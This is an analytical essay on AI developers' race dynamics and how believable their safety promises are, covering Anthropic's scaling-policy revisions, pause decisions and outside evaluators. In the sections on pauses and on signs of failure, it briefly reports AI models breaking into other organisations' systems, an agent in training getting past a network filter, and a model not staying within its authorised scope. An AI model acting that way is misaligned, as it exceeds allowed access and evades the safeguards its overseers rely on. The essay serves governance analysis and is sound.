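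Outsiders can roughly estimate a developer's chance of leading from its computing power, revenue and test scores, although today's leader may have fallen behind by the time a dangerous model arrives. The risks are much harder to estimate. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that such estimates, including the figure of more than 10% within a decade from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, are not measurements, and that some researchers put the risk at effectively zero. These figures also don't measure how much safer the world would be if Anthropic led instead of a rival, which is what matters here.

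The hardest number to estimate is *a*, because estimating it means comparing the actual race with one that never happened. Someone could measure whether the time between model releases shrinks when a new competitor arrives, but nobody knows how many percentage points of risk a lost month adds. Amodei's range is 15 points wide, while the whole benefit in the example is 3 points. The calculation is useful for working out what a developer has to believe, but it can't show that the belief is correct.

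### A model of the race

A game-theoretic model gives one reason to expect *a* to be large. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

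Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

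*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, which rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as *µ* grows, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

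| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, which makes it an information hazard. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams usually increase the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

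The model leaves out much of what Amodei relies on, since all the teams have the same enmity and none can persuade the others to be more careful by setting an example. The model therefore can't refute the claim that a careful developer helps, but it shows that competition can push equally well-meaning teams into taking large risks.

Enmity also helps separate two motives that developers tend to treat as one. A company that worries only about a rival's carelessness has a low *e*, because it would be glad to see that rival succeed safely. A company that fears what the rival would do with its success has a high *e* and more reason to skimp on safety. Amodei gives both motives, since he also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

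### George the chemist and the bean thieves

The calculation includes only the total risk, but many people think it also matters who causes the harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a young chemist called George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons. He has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches these weapons. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

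If only outcomes matter, George should obviously accept. Williams doubted that it was obvious, because this reasoning ignores the idea that each of us is especially responsible for what we do, rather than what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he lives by. If he has to give it up whenever somebody else's plans make that the efficient choice, he loses his integrity.

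Comparing an AI developer to George is too generous to the developer. George would slow the research by taking the job, because he would work with less zeal than the other candidate. A frontier developer, by contrast, hires some of the best people in the field, and its success encourages competitors to spend more.

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover (2003) considers the same excuse from a weapons scientist. He points out that the excuse would equally cover a hired killer or a police torturer, because somebody will always take the job. But he thinks consequences should decide the matter, so he looks for ones the scientist has overlooked. The scientist gives up other, more useful work. He makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and he can't campaign against it without looking like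 a hypocrite. Refusing on principle would have had a small good influence on the profession.

These side effects grow with a person's reputation. Glover says that an unknown scientist's choice may influence nobody, while Bertrand Russell's could have mattered enormously. Anthropic's influence is closer to Russell's. Its example may spread good safety practices, but it has probably also persuaded many worried researchers that working on frontier AI is respectable.

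Glover also rejects the excuse that a contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, a developer that is one of many competing to build a dangerous capability, and speeds up the work only slightly, can't treat its share of the harm as zero.

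Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the man died, but together they killed him. This argument supports the charge of complicity, that a developer shares the blame for a catastrophe even if a rival would have caused it anyway.

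Defenders can reply that the people in danger care how large the danger is, not whether a company avoids blame for it. Glover is sympathetic to this, and retells Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman who once gave an onion to a beggar. Because of that gift, an angel uses an onion to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

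The reply is very strong if building reduces the risk from 20% to 17%. Those three percentage points amount to 240 million expected deaths, and it would be strange to accept them to avoid complicity. The reply is much weaker if nobody knows whether building raises or lowers the total risk, because the developer is then certain to contribute to the danger and can only hope to reduce it as well.

### Risking other people's lives

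Häggström mainly objects that companies keep building more powerful AI without any meaningful guarantee that it won't kill everyone. He also objects that they have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. He compares them unfavorably to an imagined taxi driver who asks his passengers before trying to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

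Requiring every person's consent would not work, because each person could then veto any large project. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that he saw neither condition being met.

A defender of the replaceability argument might say that the public faces a 20% risk anyway and would gladly accept 17%. People probably would choose 17% over 20%, but they might prefer that every developer stop, which the developer didn't include as an option. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race down. A developer therefore can't claim the public's consent by guessing how people would choose between two options it picked for them. It can partly answer this objection by asking legislators for limits that would bind it too, as Amodei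 does in the same essay.

Consent to the risk from one model wouldn't cover the next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction for the sake of continued AI development. Häggström warns against treating such a figure as an allowance for each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

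### An argument that every developer can use

Every developer can make the replaceability argument at the same time. Häggström describes how the founders of DeepMind wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. The founders of OpenAI had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but four companies are now racing. He compares the reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but all of them end up worse off if everyone is.

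Suppose the risk is 20%, and four developers each expect that entering the race will remove 3 percentage points of risk and add 1. If they are no more careful than the rivals they would replace, they remove nothing and together add 4 points. The risk rises to 24%, although each of them expected to lower it. The developers that most overrate their own care are also the most likely to enter the race, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

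AI developers have strong motives to overrate this argument. It allows a company to do what would make its owners rich anyway, and it depends on numbers that nobody can check. Lecture notes on Glover's paper, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), raise the worry that people would use bad "no difference" arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover answers that people who reason well could sometimes keep such a principle to themselves. Anthropic can't do that, because the race to the top only works if other companies see what Anthropic does and copy it.

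Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over this kind of reasoning. In a post on 8 September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. He said Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He urged researchers at AI companies not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

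In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon, who had spent four months at Anthropic, described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" there about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If staff exaggerate how reckless their rivals are, they also exaggerate the benefit of beating them. This is one person's impression, and Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had little to gain from what he said.

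Mowshowitz objects to the strategy as well as the estimates. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this induces other companies to do both. He considers this a bad trade-off because he believes the safety practices at the "top" are still badly inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from there, though less powerfully.

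Amodei answers that the record supports the strategy, because Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, given the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Defenders can add that even if most developers think they are more careful than average, some of them are right. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, saying he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

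Giving up part of its lead answers the charge of bad faith, because it shows that Anthropic will sacrifice some competitive advantage for safety. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic has to lead, or show that leading has made the world safer than staying close behind would have.

### When a developer should conclude that it has failed

Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would notice that he was wrong. The argument's premises suggest some signs to look for.

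A developer can't claim that its rivals would build the technology just as fast without it if they slow down whenever it does. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before pre-training its next model is a small test of this. The argument gains support if rivals use the time to pull ahead, but if they also slow down, Anthropic's pace was probably driving theirs. Six weeks is too short to settle the question, especially since OpenAI has paused training for its own reasons.

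A developer that claims to be more careful should have a better record than its rivals. In 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems. These cases don't show which company is safer, because a company that runs more tests or searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents. Evaluators with access to both companies could compare break-ins per million runs. Anthropic could also list the demanding practices it wants rivals to adopt and count how many they adopt within a year. If rivals copied only easy practices, the race to the top would be having much less effect than Amodei hopes.

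A lead justifies the speed needed to keep it only if the developer uses it to solve safety problems before they become urgent. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Yet Hubinger says that the company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems. These statements are the most serious evidence against the argument so far, because a company without a plan can hardly claim that its superintelligence would be half as dangerous as a rival's, though abstaining would not produce a plan either.

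A developer that saw these signs could stay in business by selling its existing models without training more capable ones, or by staying deliberately behind the leaders while it continued its safety research. It should decide in advance which observations would lead it to take either step. Somebody outside the company should judge whether they have occurred, because a company worth about $2 trillion has a strong financial incentive to explain them away.

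## What makes a safety promise believable

Amodei has promised to stop if he loses faith in building AI safely. Outsiders can't test that promise until then, when the company would lose a great deal by keeping it. In the meantime, they can ask what would happen to Anthropic if it broke the promise.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitments

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off, whether or not it is true. A developer gives up nothing by saying that safety is its highest priority, and a careless developer would say the same. Cheap talk can still inform people who want the same thing, such as two drivers agreeing who goes first on a narrow bridge. It is much less useful when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true.

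A *costly signal* is an action that probably requires a greater sacrifice than an insincere speaker would make. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe because they would notice if the speaker broke it, and the speaker would be worse off for breaking it.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people can gain by giving up some of their freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it convinces the enemy that it will fight, because it can no longer retreat. Schelling noticed that companies benefit in a similar way from the right to be sued, which law textbooks list among a corporation's privileges. Few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

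In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show it is serious. It *sinks costs* when it spends something it can't get back, for example by moving troops to a border. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to be penalized only if it backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning.

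A developer that delays a profitable model sinks costs. The delay is good evidence of what its leaders care about at the time, but the lost revenue gives them no reason to delay the next model. A developer can instead tie its hands by signing a contract to pay a large sum if it trains a model without agreed safeguards. It pays no penalty while it keeps the promise, and the contract still binds it if its leaders change their minds.

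### A test for promises

Suppose a developer would gain *G* by breaking a promise. Somebody would detect the breach with probability *p*, and the developer would then lose *L*. Breaking the promise is worth *G* − *pL* on average, so a developer that cares only about money will keep it if

*pL* > *G*

For example, suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and a regulator can fine it up to 3% of that, or $0.6 billion, as the European Commission can. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $0.3 billion. If releasing a model early is worth $1 billion, the developer gains at least $0.7 billion on average by breaking its promise. Better detection wouldn't remove the incentive, because even a certain fine of $0.6 billion is less than the $1 billion gain.

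A promise is more believable if a developer that is caught must also withdraw the model and forfeit the gain, *G*. The promise then holds when *p*(*L* + *G*) > *G*. With the same fine and the same 50% chance of detection, this would deter any breach worth less than $0.6 billion, twice the previous limit.

*L* also includes lost customers, resignations and stricter laws, which could cost far more than a fine. But *G* can be very large too. If breaking a promise raised the value of a $2 trillion company by 1%, the gain would be $20 billion. A developer with principles might keep its promise anyway, in which case the test shows how much everyone else is relying on those principles.

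Outsiders can estimate *p* and *L* only if the promise is specific. It needs:

- a trigger that they can measure
- a stated action that follows
- a named person or body that decides
- someone outside the company who can check
- a cost if the company breaks it
- limits on rewriting it

People tend to overlook the limits on a company's ability to rewrite its safety promises. Without such limits, the company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it when it becomes inconvenient.

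### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stronger protections at each higher level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

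The promise was fairly specific. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. If a test showed that the model was close to the next level and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. The company would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

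Anthropic also refused to use its rivals as an excuse, writing in a footnote that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The company could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

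The policy was precise enough for Anthropic to identify where it had fallen short. In an October 2024 review, included in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

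Anthropic loosened other rules shortly before they would have applied. In its 2023 policy, it committed to defining its ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that commitment in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities did not emerge in distinct levels. In May, it narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders, and activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft mattered less than jailbreaks for the threats at that level. Those reasons may be good, but when a company changes a rule just before a deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was sensible or just convenient.

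After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained its central promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that "are not hard commitments", though Anthropic will publicly grade itself on them.

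| What a checkable promise needs | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Scheduled tests with set pass marks for some abilities | Broader descriptions, such as doubling the pace of AI progress |
| Stated action | Pause training or delay release until protections are ready | Pursue published goals and report on risks; delay only in situations that depend on rivals |
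| Named decider | A Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy | The chief executive and that officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead rests largely on rivals' risks |
| Outside verification | No outside review of compliance | A roughly yearly review of procedures; outside review of some risk reports |
| Cost of breach | None stated | None stated |
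| Limits on rewriting | The board approves after consulting the Trust | The same |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's investors, helps choose the company's directors. Outsiders can check what Anthropic does more easily under Version 3.0 than under the original, but Anthropic promises much less in the new version.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company in a "zone of ambiguity" and weakened its case for asking others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national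 security agencies. Anthropic adds in the policy that if it paused anyway, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that one company might be unable to implement some later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. But the pause clause was not conditional on that help. A reader in 2023 would reasonably have thought that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't meet a standard, since that was the clause's purpose.

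Anthropic withdrew the promise openly. It could have defined ASL-4 weakly enough to meet easily, but says it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders are better off knowing that a promise is gone than believing in an empty one. But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of those who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. "Withdrew" is probably more accurate than "broke", since Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but the difference hardly matters to anyone who had relied on the pause.

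The change had practical effects within nine months. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it might be near its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In the system card for its newest released model, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model had probably not reached the threshold.

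Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required, at minimum, security that could stop state-backed thieves. Without it, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed the model. Under version 3.0, the same kind of threshold calls for ambitious security projects, closer internal monitoring and an outside review of Anthropic's risk report, but doesn't by itself require a pause.

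Some of the new goals are easy to check because they have a clear target and a date. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with about five months of outside submissions on biological weapons. But Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

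### Promises that depend on rivals

In Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model capable of doubling the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

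Neither promise applies in a close race against one careless rival, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing and when a pause may be most needed. A secretive rival has the same effect even if it is careful, because Anthropic won't have strong evidence that it is. Suppose six rivals are all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 90% chance of confirming this for each. The chance that it can confirm all six is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so it would be free to carry on nearly half the time even though every rival was careful.

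OpenAI added a different kind of exit to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, and the announcement would let outsiders see the change. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and its safeguards could be more protective than a reckless company's and still be weak.

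A company can sincerely promise to pause if its competitors do. But if ten developers each promise to pause once the other nine have paused, all ten can keep their word without ever pausing. A single careless developer, or a false rumour that one has been careless, can also release the others from their promises.

A conditional promise becomes binding when someone other than the promiser decides whether the condition has been met, and when everyone's duty begins at the same time. Many treaties work this way, taking effect for all their members once enough countries have ratified them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditional promises have neither feature.

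### How companies have kept voluntary pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February and to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Each company sets its own limits, and nobody can penalise it for ignoring them.

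Several signatories missed the deadline. Anthropic's 2025 policy lists the Seoul commitments among the pledges it helped satisfy. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks a company can't control, since Anthropic now says it can't make such a promise without regard to what its rivals do. This had no formal consequence because the Seoul commitments don't provide for one.

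*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not copying one another. The scores measure only the quality of the promises, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

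In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded sixteen companies on how well they kept eight pledges that the Biden administration had collected from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

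The grades depend on what companies have disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security could also get a zero. The study is therefore a poor measure of how safe the weights are but a better one of credibility, because outsiders can't rely on a promise when they see no evidence that the company is keeping it.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Developers also paused work several times in 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its *reinforcement learning* (the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier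 training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

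| Action | Did an earlier promise require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI delays parts of GPT-6 Astra's development to strengthen safeguards | Largely. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in | Not clearly. The pause followed an incident, not a capability threshold |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | No. Version 3.0 has no such rule |
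| OpenAI pauses training and use of its top models with tools | Not clearly, for the same reason as its August pause |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably not. The 2025 thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, but not obedience to limits |
| Anthropic delays pre-training its next model and pauses general releases | No. Its policy leaves it free to pause but did not make it do so |

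Most of these pauses were discretionary. They are evidence that the companies will give something up for safety, and against the view that commercial pressure always overrides it. Discretion also let the companies respond to the danger of agents escaping from their tests, which their thresholds did not cover. A company that did only what its framework required might have carried on. But outsiders can't tell from a discretionary pause when the next one will happen or how long it will last.

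Anthropic's delay at the end of the year is the hardest to assess. Amodei explained that safety and security have to keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the company acted before anything went wrong.

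Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date, nobody outside will see training begin in January, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. It had also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so that quarter's products arrived on time. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement. If investors reward a delay, it is a much weaker signal of sincerity, because an insincere company would delay too. But the rise is poor evidence that investors rewarded this delay, since index funds had to buy the shares that same day.

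The prospectus partly resolves doubt about whether the delay was real. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, had already disclosed to investors a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a company that lies in a prospectus can face legal action. This is an example of Schelling's right to be sued. But the legal risk supports only the claim that a delay took place, and Anthropic can change its plans later without having lied.

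The filing also came two weeks before Anthropic decided that it had met its AI research threshold, so the decision can't have triggered the original delay.

Amodei has listed other costly choices, including strict filters on biology questions, holding back Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. A costly choice is strong evidence of good intentions only if the company could comfortably have chosen otherwise.

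Anthropic has also adopted a rule that comes closer to a commitment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The action and the period are clear, but the company decides which models count and which research falls under the rule's exemption for safety work. Anthropic names no penalty for breaking the rule, and Amodei calls it an experiment. An evaluator working inside the company could check the dates but would find it harder to judge the exemption, because a better training method often makes a model both safer and more capable.

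### Can a company's structure make it keep its word?

A company can also limit its own freedom to act by giving somebody else power over its leaders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good alongside investors' interests. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including electing the remaining directors.

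This protects the company's leaders from investors who want faster releases more than it protects the public from the leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from his reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also considers the Trust a good governance body, but not one that specialises in AI safety.

A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that the board could fire the chief executive for the public's benefit and win in court, even if it expected shareholders to suffer, as long as it had used a reasonable process to consider their interests. But the commenter doubts that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

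Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it more likely that somebody will notice a broken promise. But Anthropic's procedure for changing its safety policy requires only that the board consult the Trust. When the company withdrew its pause commitment in February, the Trust therefore either accepted the change or lacked the formal power to block it.

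A board's formal power to stop a model may not be enough to make a safety promise believable. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that expects the same response will hesitate to stop a profitable model.

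Employees can do a lot to enforce a safety promise or to undermine it. Version 3.0 gives most of Anthropic's staff the unredacted risk reports, lets them report violations anonymously, and rules out agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. These provisions should make violations more likely to be detected. But many employees own shares, so a long pause could cost them a lot of money.

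Anthropic could make its promises harder to rewrite by requiring the Trust's consent and six months' notice before it loosens a safety rule. It could still tighten rules immediately. Under this requirement, Anthropic could have announced the end of its pause commitment in February 2026 but would have stayed bound by it until late August.

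## Outside evaluators, common limits and law

Even if Anthropic had to give six months' notice before loosening a rule, outsiders would still need a way to learn when it broke one, and a less careful rival could continue as before. An outside evaluator working inside the company can report a breach, and a limit that several developers accept restrains the rivals too. A law can require both and punish developers that refuse. By early December 2026, Anthropic had let evaluators in, but a common limit and a law on the pace of development were still proposals.

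Amodei had called for all of this in September, in a three-step plan. Developers would first admit embedded evaluators. Democratic governments and industry would then work together to govern the pace of AI. The United States would also seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

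On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the non-profit METR. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

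Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when a question requires them. It worries that these details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. METR keeps the team's work separate even from its own researchers on other Anthropic projects.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers.

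| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions publicly |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which covers some of the company's hardest judgements, but it needs permission to publish its views on them. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

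Earlier that week Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR proposed terms for developers: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Privacy matters because employees are unlikely to report a broken rule in front of their manager.

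In mid-October, OpenAI's pledge to match this arrangement was still only a promise, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### What METR has published

METR was reviewing Anthropic's work before the team moved in. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because better evidence, including its own tests, had appeared since. A reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published this criticism.

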